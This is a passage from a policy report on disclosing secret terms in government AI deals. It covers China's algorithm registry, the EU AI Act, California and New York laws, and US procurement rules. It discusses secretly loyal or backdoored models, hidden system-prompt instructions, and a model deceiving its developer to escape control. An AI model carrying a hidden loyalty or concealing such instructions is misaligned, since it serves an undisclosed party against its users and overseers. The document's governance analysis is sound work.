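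Term B has the model avoid a border dispute, and none of the four reasons fits it well. The ministry might say that publishing the term would inflame the dispute, which could occasionally be a good diplomatic reason. But anyone who uses the model can discover the restriction by asking about the border. If the ministry lets citizens use the assistant, they should at least know that it avoids the topic.

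Term C, which makes the model favour the ministry in rare situations, works only if it is secret. Publishing it would do no harm except to remove the ministry's advantage. The ministry might claim that the term protects it from impostors, for instance by making the model refuse orders from someone posing as a minister. It could then publish that purpose and keep the detection method secret. If the ministry can't state any purpose in public, the reviewer should ask it to remove the term, because secrecy would only help the term work.

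### Can a reviewer judge the terms in secret?

Regulators in other industries regularly get access that the public does not. Kolt and colleagues point out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators get privileged access to new products. Heidy Khlaaf, in comments republished by the AI Now Institute, says that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Carly Tryens for "structured transparency", in which auditors examine sensitive material inside a secure computing environment, so the developer does not have to choose between handing over everything and refusing access.

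The most serious doubt about the second premise is whether the right reviewer exists. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, note that every institution now positioned to evaluate leading models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. These agencies have good reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign state, but not one that favours the executive itself. They might examine Term C competently and see nothing wrong with it.

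One answer is to choose a different reviewer. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient must keep information secure, understand the technology, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to act impartially. They admit that governments still have to develop this combination of qualities. They also suggest sending different information to different bodies, so a cybersecurity agency might examine the removed safeguards while another body examines the permitted uses.

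That answer works better for facts than for values. A technically skilled reviewer can establish that the model avoids the border dispute, but whether a ministry should buy such a model is a political question, on which an expert's opinion carries no special weight. Even an honest, independent and well-equipped reviewer may therefore be the wrong person to make the final decision on such terms.

### Can the reviewer's judgement change anything?

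A reviewer who must keep a deal confidential cannot publicly embarrass a ministry that ignores its concerns, and the ministry may even tell critics that an independent body has looked at the contract. This is a good objection to the third premise when the reviewer can only give advice. A reviewer who can block a deal or suspend a system needs publicity less, though few reviewers may have such powers.

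The prospect of review can also affect what goes into a contract. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the think tank FAI, suggests that developers may welcome evaluations because they make pressure easier to resist. If a minister's aide asks for a hidden instruction, the developer can truthfully reply that an evaluator would find it. This could work well against Term C, but only if the aide believes that the evaluator would see the side letter and could detect the behaviour.

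So the three premises are plausible for some terms and some reviewers. Where they hold, confidential disclosure is clearly better than complete secrecy, but whether it is better than publication depends on what the public loses by not seeing the terms.

### What only publication provides

Users need to know whom a model serves to decide how far to trust it. *AI Integrity*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that over 60% of US federal employees use AI daily. Dillingham and colleagues describe how a model can influence such people without lying, for example by how it orders policy options. An analyst who knows about Term B would look up the border dispute elsewhere. If only a reviewer knows about the term, the analyst may take the model's silence to mean there is nothing to say.

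Publication also lets many people look for mistakes. In TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Ball and Kokotajlo compare published specifications with open-source software, which tends to become more secure because outsiders find problems. Rival companies and journalists have an extra incentive to look. A reviewer with a small staff and forty contracts to read could easily miss a clause that a specialist would notice.

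Two chatbot scandals show what outsiders can find without seeing a contract. Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of Vikings and Nazi soldiers, which the AI Futures Project traces to a line in the prompt that also told the model not to reveal its guidelines. Google apologised and replaced the model within three weeks, according to the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants mandatory public disclosure. The group argues that people discovered the change only because it so clumsily contradicted basic history. xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's prompt. Neither case is known to have involved a deal, but a customer could order a hidden instruction just as easily, and a subtle one might go unnoticed for years.

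Finally, only people who know about a deal can vote against the politicians who signed it. Sam Altman announced that the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's principles on surveillance and weapons, and wrote that "we put them into our agreement". The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof. A cleared reviewer could have checked the statement, but voters would have had to trust the reviewer instead of Altman. Ball and Kokotajlo consider it a basic democratic right to know what goals and principles powerful AI systems learn to follow.

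Publication also has limits. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company could evade prompt transparency by building a bias into the model during training. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that the developer writes into a specification, but that finding secret loyalties requires technical work because people design them to escape scrutiny. If the ministry and the developer hide Term C from everyone, the contract they publish under a disclosure law won't include it.

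### Publishing part of a deal

A government can show the full contract only to a reviewer and still publish some information about the deal. The minimum is a notice that the deal exists, with the names of the parties and a statement of whether the model's behaviour differs from the standard version. That statement is the most important part, because without it the notice would resemble the Pentagon's announcements, which gave journalists leads to pursue but no hint about refusals.

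A regulator could also publish counts of deals by type. Suppose it announces that developers reported forty government deals in a year, of which twelve lower refusal rates, three make a model avoid a topic and one makes a model favour its customer. Legislators would know what to ask about without the public learning who signed the last one. But when there are few parties, counts protect them poorly. If only one ministry in the country buys AI models, a count of one identifies it. The count would also miss Term C if the developer had left the side letter out of its report.

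A public summary can explain more, especially if the reviewer writes it. For the invented contract, a useful summary would state that the ministry's model answers more weapons questions than the standard version, that it avoids one topic in foreign affairs, and that the reviewer objected to a third term. A summary that said only "The review raised no concerns" would be almost worthless by comparison. According to MINT Research, a new Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them from January 2028. These audits will assess whether a developer complies with its obligations, so they will not necessarily examine what it has promised to a particular ministry.

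Another option is to publish the contract after a fixed period. The right delay depends on the reason for secrecy. Details of a filter lose most of their value to attackers once the developer retires the model, perhaps within a year or two, while information about military sources could stay dangerous for decades. It would therefore make more sense to set different dates for different terms than one date for the whole contract. But if ministers face an election every four years and the contract is published after ten, the people who agreed to Term B may have left office by the time voters learn about it.

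These methods can also be combined. The ministry could announce the deal at signing, the reviewer could publish a summary a few months later, and the full text could follow when the model is retired. Only the operational details would need to stay confidential after that.

### Who should see redacted rules of behaviour?

Published proposals agree that outsiders should know more about how developers want their models to behave, but differ on who should read the parts that stay secret. Most are about specifications, safety reports or model tests, so applying them to contracts takes some interpretation.

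Ball and Kokotajlo propose that developers publish their specifications, whether under law, voluntary commitments or industry standards. They mention redactions only for safety cases, in which a developer explains why its models will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. The public versions of these safety cases could omit sensitive intellectual property. Ball and Kokotajlo do not say who, if anyone, would read the omitted passages, and regulators would not have to approve the safety cases.

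The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo directs, more specifically recommends publishing both prompts and specifications. It would let companies black out dangerous passages if they explain why and give people a reason to trust that the redaction is honest. In its example, a company shows a list of bomb-making techniques to a fictional "Union Of Concerned Bomb Scientists", which confirms that the passage is useful and contains no unrelated instructions that should alarm the public. This is a small case of confidential disclosure, with the outside experts as reviewers. Although the company picks the experts in this example, their statement would be much more informative than a general assurance because it addresses whether the company has used the redaction to hide something else.

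The project expects ordinary corporate law and whistleblower protection to deter companies from publishing one specification and training on another. An employee who exposed the secret version could receive a reward, and the company could face securities fraud charges. A contract with a ministry would be harder to police this way if employees with security clearances risked prosecution for talking about it.

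The framework proposed by Kolt and colleagues does not send reports directly to the public. Only government bodies receive information about development and deployment, including the fields in which customers use a model and the tasks it performs there. Information about risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to developers that contribute their own reports. Reports to those groups could omit the developer's name, but trustworthy government bodies should receive reports that include it. This seems to mean that only the government would learn which uses the ministry was permitted, while experts and competitors might learn that the developer had weakened a safeguard.

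The proposals on secret loyalties focus on testing. FAI defines a secret loyalty as training that makes a model advance a particular actor's interests at every opportunity, whereas a backdoor needs a specific trigger. Term C could be either, depending on how the developer builds it. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team that tests the models government uses and reports the results to Congress and, "where possible", the public. FAI suggests the team could be part of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Neither version specifies who would decide when publication is possible.

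IAPS would keep more of the work among developers, security agencies and specialists. It recommends government-led attack exercises, voluntary security standards, a centre where developers and national security agencies share information about threats, and new research programmes. None of these requires a developer to publish its rules of behaviour. They suit cases where a foreign spy has tampered with a model, since the developer and the government both want to find the tampering. But when the developer and the government have agreed on the change, as in Term C, they would learn nothing new from the centre.

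## What does China's algorithm registry tell the regulator and not the public?

AI companies in China routinely submit information to a registry run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The CAC publishes only a small part of what they file. Most filings concern the companies' own products, and the CAC did not build the registry to uncover deployment deals. But if a deal changes how a public chatbot behaves, the chatbot may have to go through the registry before anyone can use it.

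### Three sets of rules

The registry began with rules that took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, such as the software that picks the next video in an app. Providers must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", the official terms for being able to sway opinion or move people to act together. Article 24 gives the provider ten working days after launch to file its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that a deadline after launch suggests that filing is a simple notification.

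Rules from late 2022 extended these duties to "deep synthesis", a category that largely overlaps with generative AI. The rules distinguish companies that offer a service from companies that supply the technology behind it. Baidu does both, so it filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for the products it sells to business clients.

The third set, the interim measures on generative AI, has been in force since August 2023. Article 17 repeats the two duties, and the measures also require a chatbot's output to reflect "core socialist values". When this set was still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, described information control as a central goal of all three.

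The text of the 2023 measures did not change the filing procedure, but in practice the authorities added a second, much stricter filing for large generative models. They kept the ordinary algorithm filing, which lawyers told Bit Wise was largely a formality. A company usually completes the ordinary filing first, then the large-model filing if its product is generative AI for the public.

### What companies file and what the public can read

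The CAC published the first thirty algorithm filings in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022) found in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* that most were a single page with six short answers, so general that an outsider could have guessed them. Weibo, a social media platform, explained that it compiles its list of popular searches by adding up search, discussion and sharing figures and multiplying the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient".

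Companies had filed more than that. Sheehan and Du worked out how much more from screenshots in the registry's user manual, and Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* also uses screenshots from the manual. The table combines the two accounts.

| Subject | What the company files | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name, registration number, address, licence, monthly active users | At least the name |
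| Product | Name, functions, type of customer, means of access, real-name rules, earlier government approvals | At least the name |
| Algorithm | Type, name, version, launch date, field of use, short description | A general account of its purpose and how it works |
| Training data | Names and sources of open and in-house data sets | Nothing specific |
| Personal data | Whether inputs include biometric or identity information | Whatever the company chooses to mention |
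| Security self-assessment | A report of up to 20 MB | Nothing |
| Strategy; risks and their prevention | Two sections that the manual names but does not show | Nothing specific |
| Text for publication | A document of up to 20 MB | The text, written by the company |

Sheehan and Du say companies must list their training data sets, while Pekingnology says they may leave that whole part blank. If Pekingnology is right, the regulator could know little more about the data than the public does. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the self-assessment, which could be anything from a careful study to a few pages of assurances. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the filing gives officials direct access to the code.

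Alibaba's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, the company's public statement on the filings for its Qwen assistant, explains that a safety filter checks each request, and any request that fails gets a stock safe reply. A second filter checks the model's answer. The statement does not tell users which subjects trigger either filter.

The manual shows no field for a customer's name, a contract or a change made at a customer's request. The closest field is "Type of customer". A company might mention a deal in its self-assessment, but the manual's screenshots show no requirement to do so.

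### The filing for large models

The large-model filing requires much more. A company applies through the provincial branch of the CAC, which passes the file up to the national office, according to Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, lists five attachments:

- a security self-assessment
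- a "model service agreement"
- the rules that staff follow when they label training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions

The company also creates test accounts so that officials can question the model before launch. If the officials dislike the answers, the company trains the model further and they test it again, which can take several rounds. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, which they did not name. Nobody has published what the testers ask, but all the insiders expected them to focus on content.

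Official standards give some idea of what the testers look for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a February 2024 standard that names more than 30 safety risks. Some, such as biased output and leaks of personal information, would worry regulators in any country. Others concern how to answer questions about China's political system and history.

The standard also sets refusal rates. The provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank that the model is supposed to refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider draws another 300 from a bank that the model is supposed to answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. A chatbot that avoided all political questions would therefore fail. The invented ministry's Term A, the cut in refusals on weapons analysis, is a similar target, and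 a reviewer with test accounts and an agreed set of questions could check it in much the same way.

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), took over on 1 November 2025 and has an annex on assessment methods. In the introduction to its English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

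### Is the "model service agreement" a deal?

The second attachment is probably the provider's standard agreement with its users. Bit Wise doesn't explain who signs it, but Article 9 of the 2023 measures requires a provider to enter into a service agreement with the users who register for its service, and the measures count organisations as well as individuals as users. The agreement would bind a business client that signs up on the standard terms, but the client would not have negotiated it. If the attachment were a deployment deal instead, the registry would be a channel for confidential disclosure.

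If this reading is correct, the CAC receives a document that anyone can see when opening an account. A provider could submit it without showing the CAC any private contract or side letter.

### The latest figures and recent changes

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts two kinds of entry, filings and registrations. Filing applies to generative AI services, including models that companies train or substantially alter. An application that directly calls a model already on file needs only a lighter registration with a local office. The CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest totals. Earlier totals come from two MLex reports, *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and from ABC Color's *China eleva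 a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registration, the lighter route, is growing faster than filing. Registered applications more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while filed services grew by about two thirds. ABC Color warns that these figures are not counts of models or companies.

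Enforcement has become stricter. A 2025 campaign targeted unfiled models, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, and failure to file or register became a priority of another campaign in April 2026. By July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, though Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies, does not say how many of these cases involved a missing filing.

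The CAC has also started to announce new kinds of service separately, including AI that runs on the phone itself and AI that imitates a human companion, for which special rules took effect in July 2026 (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, 2026). Officials in Beijing say that individual guidance has cut the average filing time to two months (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). It is harder to tell whether the rounds of testing have changed. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 already said the procedure was constantly changing, and one said that the CAC was considering full review only for high-risk models because it could not keep up.

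### Registration or licensing?

Scholars disagree about how much power the procedure gives the CAC. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who have observed that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and need no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

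The text of the rules supports Zhang, since Article 17 of the 2023 measures refers only to assessment and filing. No company formally fails, either, because one that does not satisfy the officials can adjust its model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of China's 305 models had completed the filing, but this is poor evidence of rejections, because 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

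For large public models, however, Sheehan's description fits the practice much better. Officials test the product before launch, and it stays offline until they accept the filing. Apple, for example, announced its Apple Intelligence features in 2024, but the CAC did not list them until 15 July 2026. Bloomberg's *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China* treats the listing as permission to release them. Apple also changed the underlying models in the meantime, so the regulator may not have caused the whole delay.

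Zhang's description still fits the 955 applications that local offices have registered, and perhaps the ordinary algorithm filing. The distinction matters for deals because an official who only registers a service can learn about a behaviour modification, while one who can keep the service offline can have the modification removed or insist on new ones.

### Which private deals would the registry reveal?

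One of the filed services involves a deployment deal between Apple and Alibaba. The July notice covered seven services that run on phones, and in Yesky's list of them, *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*, Apple's entry bears only Apple's own brand. The entry for Nubia, a phone maker, includes the name of ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao. A reader could guess Nubia's partner from the list but not Apple's. Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026) relied instead on Alibaba, which confirmed its own role, and on an unnamed source, who said that Baidu's models were also involved.

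Even with the partners' names, the public does not know whether Alibaba's model refuses different requests on an iPhone than in Alibaba's own app, or which company decides what it refuses. CAC officials could check for differences by testing both versions. They would have to see the contract to learn which company decides, and it is not known whether they asked for it.

The CAC requires applications that are already online to display the name and filing number of the model they use. The public can therefore identify the supplier behind many services without relying on a lawsuit or a leak, but can't see the terms of the deals.

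Many deals never reach the registry. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 filings, notes that the registry excludes companies' internal systems, military and other non-public development, and overseas operations. Neither a Chinese equivalent of the Pentagon's contracts nor a Chinese developer's deal with a foreign state would therefore appear in it. It is not entirely clear whether products for business customers are covered. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" broadly and sometimes include products meant only for companies.

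If the invented ministry were Chinese and only its staff used the assistant, the ministry would probably not have to file anything. The Beijing Lawyers Association's *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025), a compliance guide to government AI contracts, has a chapter on the model itself, so the parties can get legal advice, but legal advice is not an outside review.

If the ministry opened the assistant to citizens, it would have to either register or file the assistant, depending on how the developer made the changes. According to Mondaq, a model's filing status usually does not change when a developer writes ordinary prompts, connects the model to a document collection or sets an output format. Substantial further training may require a new filing, but the rules set no threshold. Companies have to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed substantially, who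 controls the model and who is responsible for its output.

So retraining the model for Term A might bring the ministry's version before the regulator. Term B, on the border dispute, and Term C, on favouring the ministry, each need only a line in the system prompt, and the developer would probably not have to file that prompt. The assistant would go through the lighter local registration, which mainly establishes who runs the application, which model it calls and how the operator handles safety.

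Qian found that the registry generally doesn't show new versions of a model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry. A developer could change a model's behaviour for a customer after filing it, and the public entry would look the same. The CAC may notice anyway, since Bit Wise describes continuing contact between officials and companies after launch. Some changes do get recorded. A headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) indicates that Apple had added tablets and laptops to its filing by November 2026, though a new type of device is easier for a regulator to notice than a new line in a prompt.

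### When the regulator orders the changes

The CAC reviews changes to how models behave and also demands them. A developer changes its model to satisfy the CAC and gets access to the Chinese market in return. The CAC is not an ordinary counterparty, though, because it buys nothing and signs no contract with the developer.

Suppose officials testing a chatbot tell its developer to make it avoid the border dispute in Term B. The developer adds the place names to its keyword list, retrains the model and resubmits it. The file now records the change in detail, and officials can use their test accounts to confirm that it works. This is close to ideal by the usual measures of confidential disclosure, since the reviewer has the documents, the model and the power to block it. But nobody has asked whether the chatbot should avoid the subject, because the officials who could question the order are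 the ones who gave it.

The officials might have good reasons for some of their demands. A rule against leaking personal data, for example, protects users regardless of who wrote it. But when a demand serves the government's own interests, the filing does not protect users from it. Sheehan and Du observe that the registry does not invite Chinese citizens to evaluate bias and lets the government define what counts as a risk. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) reports that political requirements are increasingly built into the design and operation of AI systems.

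The CAC publishes only successful filings. A chatbot that passes on the first attempt gets an entry that looks the same as one that passes after five rounds of retraining, so outsiders cannot learn what the second developer changed or whether it objected. Publishing the number of rounds and the general subject of each of the CAC's objections would reveal a lot about its demands without disclosing a list of blocked words. But a regulator that wants its influence to go unnoticed has no reason to publish either.

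This secrecy could also hide private deals. If a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss a company's factory accident, the cause could be an official demand, the developer's own caution or a contract term that the company paid for. Users who often see unexplained refusals are unlikely to suspect that a company paid for one.

The secrecy is far from complete, though. The measures and standards are public, so a careful reader can learn which subjects the government considers sensitive and then question the chatbots about them. Nobody outside the Pentagon's circle can question OpenAI's "Mission Models" this way. But questioning a chatbot could easily miss a rarely triggered term like Term C.

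### What the registry does well

The CAC is one of the few reviewers that can question a model before its release and keep it offline until satisfied. It does this for hundreds of services a year, so a secure route for documents and test accounts seems workable at that scale. A regulator with different aims could use the same tools to look for modifications that harm users.

The published entries are also useful, though they contain little detail. Qian used them to show that private companies lead the development of AI in China, and that state bodies mostly build or deploy specialised tools. Her count includes seven customer-service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals. Anyone investigating deals between developers and state bodies could start from such a list, but the closed part of the European Union's planned register will not give the public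 one.

A registry can also help the regulator ask better questions. Sheehan and Du argue that Chinese officials previously "didn't know what they didn't know", and that even a sketchy filing shows them where to demand more. In one meeting, according to a report that Sheehan and Du cite, ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The large-model filing, introduced within about two years of the first rules, suggests that the regulator learned to ask for more.

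To cover private deals, the form would also need to ask, at a minimum, whether anyone outside the company has requested a change in the model's behaviour, and if so, who they were and what they requested. The CAC could publish the yes-or-no answer and keep the details confidential. If the form also asked about requests from the state, the CAC would have to account for its own requests.

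## What do American and European regulators and buyers learn in confidence?

European and American officials learn about AI models through several separate laws, orders and purchasing rules, written mostly with accidents, cyberattacks or political bias in mind. Neither the European Union nor the United States has an office that, like the CAC, examines every large public chatbot and keeps it offline until satisfied. Officials learn of a deployment deal only if one of their existing laws, orders or rules happens to cover it. To see whether any would cover the invented ministry's contract, suppose that the ministry is first European and then American, and that its supplier is a large developer to which all the rules apply.

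### The closed part of Europe's register

The EU's AI Act (2024) creates a database of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that covers uses such as screening job applicants or assessing claims for welfare benefits. The provider must register a system before putting it on the market, and a public authority must register its own use. Article 71 makes most of the database public, but Article 49 puts systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read. Those authorities are data protection supervisors or bodies with similar guarantees of independence. An amending law postponed the duties on these systems to December 2027, so nobody has to file in the closed section yet.

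The closed section contains less detail than the public one, even though its readers have to keep it confidential. The provider of a policing system gives its own name, the system's name and purpose, whether the system is still in use, and the countries where it is available. It leaves out the short description of the system's data and operating logic that a public entry requires. A police force that uses the system gives its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but not the summaries of its assessments of fundamental rights and data protection.

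A regulator therefore learns little more from the entry than whom to ask. The national authority can then demand the technical documentation, in which the provider must explain the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. If the authority finds a serious risk, it can order the provider to correct the system or withdraw it from the market. The Act does not require the provider to include the sales contract in the documentation. A provider that built something like Term C, the secret preference for the ministry, would arguably have to record it as a design choice, but one willing to hide the term in a side letter would probably omit it from the documentation too.

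Article 78 of the EU AI Act obliges everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, investigations and security interests. Before disclosing information on police or border systems that authorities have exchanged in confidence, an authority must consult both the authority that supplied it and the agency that uses the system if disclosure would endanger security. The agency can object, but the text does not give it a veto. When a police or immigration agency has developed the system itself, the documentation stays on the agency's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it.

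None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 2 excludes them, whether a public body or a private company operates them. However, a military system that the police also use comes under the Act for its police use. If the invented ministry runs the armed forces and only its defence staff use the assistant, the assistant will not appear in the register and the inspectors will not learn of it.

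A civilian ministry would probably not have to register the assistant either. Weapons analysis isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Term B concerns a border dispute, but the list's section on borders is about judging people, such as by assessing their visa or asylum applications. If the ministry also used the assistant to help decide asylum claims, it would have to register that use, but the entry would contain nothing about Terms A, B or C.

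### What the AI Office receives about models

European officials learn much more about behaviour from the Act's separate rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), drafted by independent experts, sets out a voluntary way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must still satisfy the Act by other means.

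Signatories send a report on each of these models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Among other things, the report describes:

- the versions of the model that the developer supplies or uses, and how their safeguards and risks differ
- the principles the model should follow, and how it should rank conflicting instructions
- the topics on which it should refuse
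- its system prompt

Of all the rules in this section, these come closest to requiring disclosure of behaviour modifications. The developer must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market, although it may send an interim version first and the full one up to fifteen business days later. It must send updates within five business days of confirming them. Article 78 protects the confidentiality of the contents. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce the risks. The summary leaves out passages that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

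The AI Office can ask for more documents, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are the powers a reviewer of deals would need, but the office may use them only to enforce the AI Act.

The report might include some terms of the ministry's contract and not others. If the weapons questions in Term A touch on chemical or biological weapons, the ministry's version has weaker safeguards against a systemic risk, and the developer should describe the difference. The developer has less reason to do so if the questions are about tanks. Term B might appear in the list of refused topics or the system prompt, but a developer could reasonably read those items as referring only to its standard model and leave out a line it wrote for one customer. Term C would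 belong in the report if it amounted to harmful manipulation on a large scale, but that is hard to argue for a preference that appears in rare situations at one ministry.

The Code also lets signatories redact what national security law requires them to withhold, including the law of countries outside the EU. An American developer could presumably omit a version like Claude Gov from its European report if US secrecy rules forbade describing it. It is less clear whether a developer could omit a version built for a European defence ministry, because the military exclusion in Article 2 refers to AI systems, while the reports are about models. The developer would still have to report on the model it sells to everyone, but it could argue that the report needn't cover a version built only for military use.

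### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set up two confidential channels to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. Through the first, the largest developers send summaries, normally every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from their own use of their models, for example to write software.

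The second channel is for critical safety incidents, which a developer must report within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law's narrow definition includes deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

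SB 53 exempts both kinds of document from the state's public records law. The Office may share them with the governor, legislators and other agencies, and from 2027 it must publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the developers. The Office can't block a model, but the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

The ministry's contract fits neither channel, because a customer's use isn't internal and signing a contract isn't an incident. The public part of SB 53 comes closer, because it requires a developer to publish a short report when it makes a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, available to a third party. If retraining for Term A counts as a substantial modification, the ministry's version could need its own public report. But the report only has to state the intended uses and the restrictions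 that apply generally, so it could omit special terms for one customer. The developer may also redact information to protect trade secrets or national security if it explains in general terms what it removed and why.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency that wanted to keep its version out of a California report could also try, then, to write a conflicting secrecy clause into the contract.

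New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Its normal deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A financial regulator is used to handling companies' secrets, but under this law, too, it would learn about the ministry's version only after something had gone badly wrong.

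### What federal buyers receive

American federal agencies get documents about how a model behaves because they are buying it, so they are parties to the deal rather than outside reviewers. An agency can use the documents to find behaviour it did not order, such as a bias the developer built in to benefit itself or someone else, but the documents do not protect the public from behaviour the agency ordered.

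Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires the large language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can easily see them. Suppliers can show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Under the order, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, must avoid demanding model weights where practicable and allow exceptions for national security systems.

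OMB carried out the order in memorandum M-26-04 of 11 December 2025, and the Defense Department followed with its own purchasing guidance in October 2026. As MeriTalk describes that guidance, contractors may have to provide:

- their acceptable use policy
- documentation of the model or system
- material for the people who will use it
- a way to report answers that seem to break the two principles

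For riskier uses, buyers may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and other controls that affect the model's answers. If the department notifies a contractor in writing of an apparent violation, the contractor has fifteen business days to respond. The rules are meant to count as material terms of the contract, which gives the department legal grounds to act when a contractor won't correct a violation. Individual parts of the department may adapt the wording to each purchase.

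GSA's first draft clause, from early 2026, went further. It would have required suppliers to hand over, on request, documents on how the model makes decisions and on its known biases, including biases from commercial or political considerations, endorsements and "fraudulent/corrupt interests". A preference for a third party like the one in Term C would fit that description well. But the draft covered only existing commercial documentation, so a supplier that had never written down such a bias would have had no documents about it to hand over. The parties to an order could also have agreed to change some of the duties, including the seven-day warning about weakened guardrails.

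After industry objected, GSA published a narrower version in June and asked for comments by 3 August. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the changes. The clause now applies only when a language model processes government data, and not when the model is part of a common commercial product such as a word processor. Suppliers do not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. The government's licence covers the purposes of the contract instead of any lawful purpose. Before charging a supplier the cost of removing a biased system, the government has to give written notice, explain its reasons in confidence and let the supplier fix the problem.

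The trade secret exemption would let a supplier withhold its retraining methods, though the buyer could still measure the result. GSA seems aware of the danger of hidden changes, since it asks commenters whether the clause deals adequately with foreign control of a model, where alterations "could covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions".

If the ministry were a US department, it would already have the contract and would learn nothing new about the three terms from these documents. Its staff might learn something, for instance because an instruction to avoid the border dispute would be easier to defend under Executive Order 14319 if they could see it. But a staff member who objected to the instruction would be complaining to the department that had asked for it. If the ministry belonged to another country, American buyers would probably not learn of its contract, because GSA's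 draft covers the systems that a supplier uses for the US government.

### The secret framework for frontier models

The newest American channel starts with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

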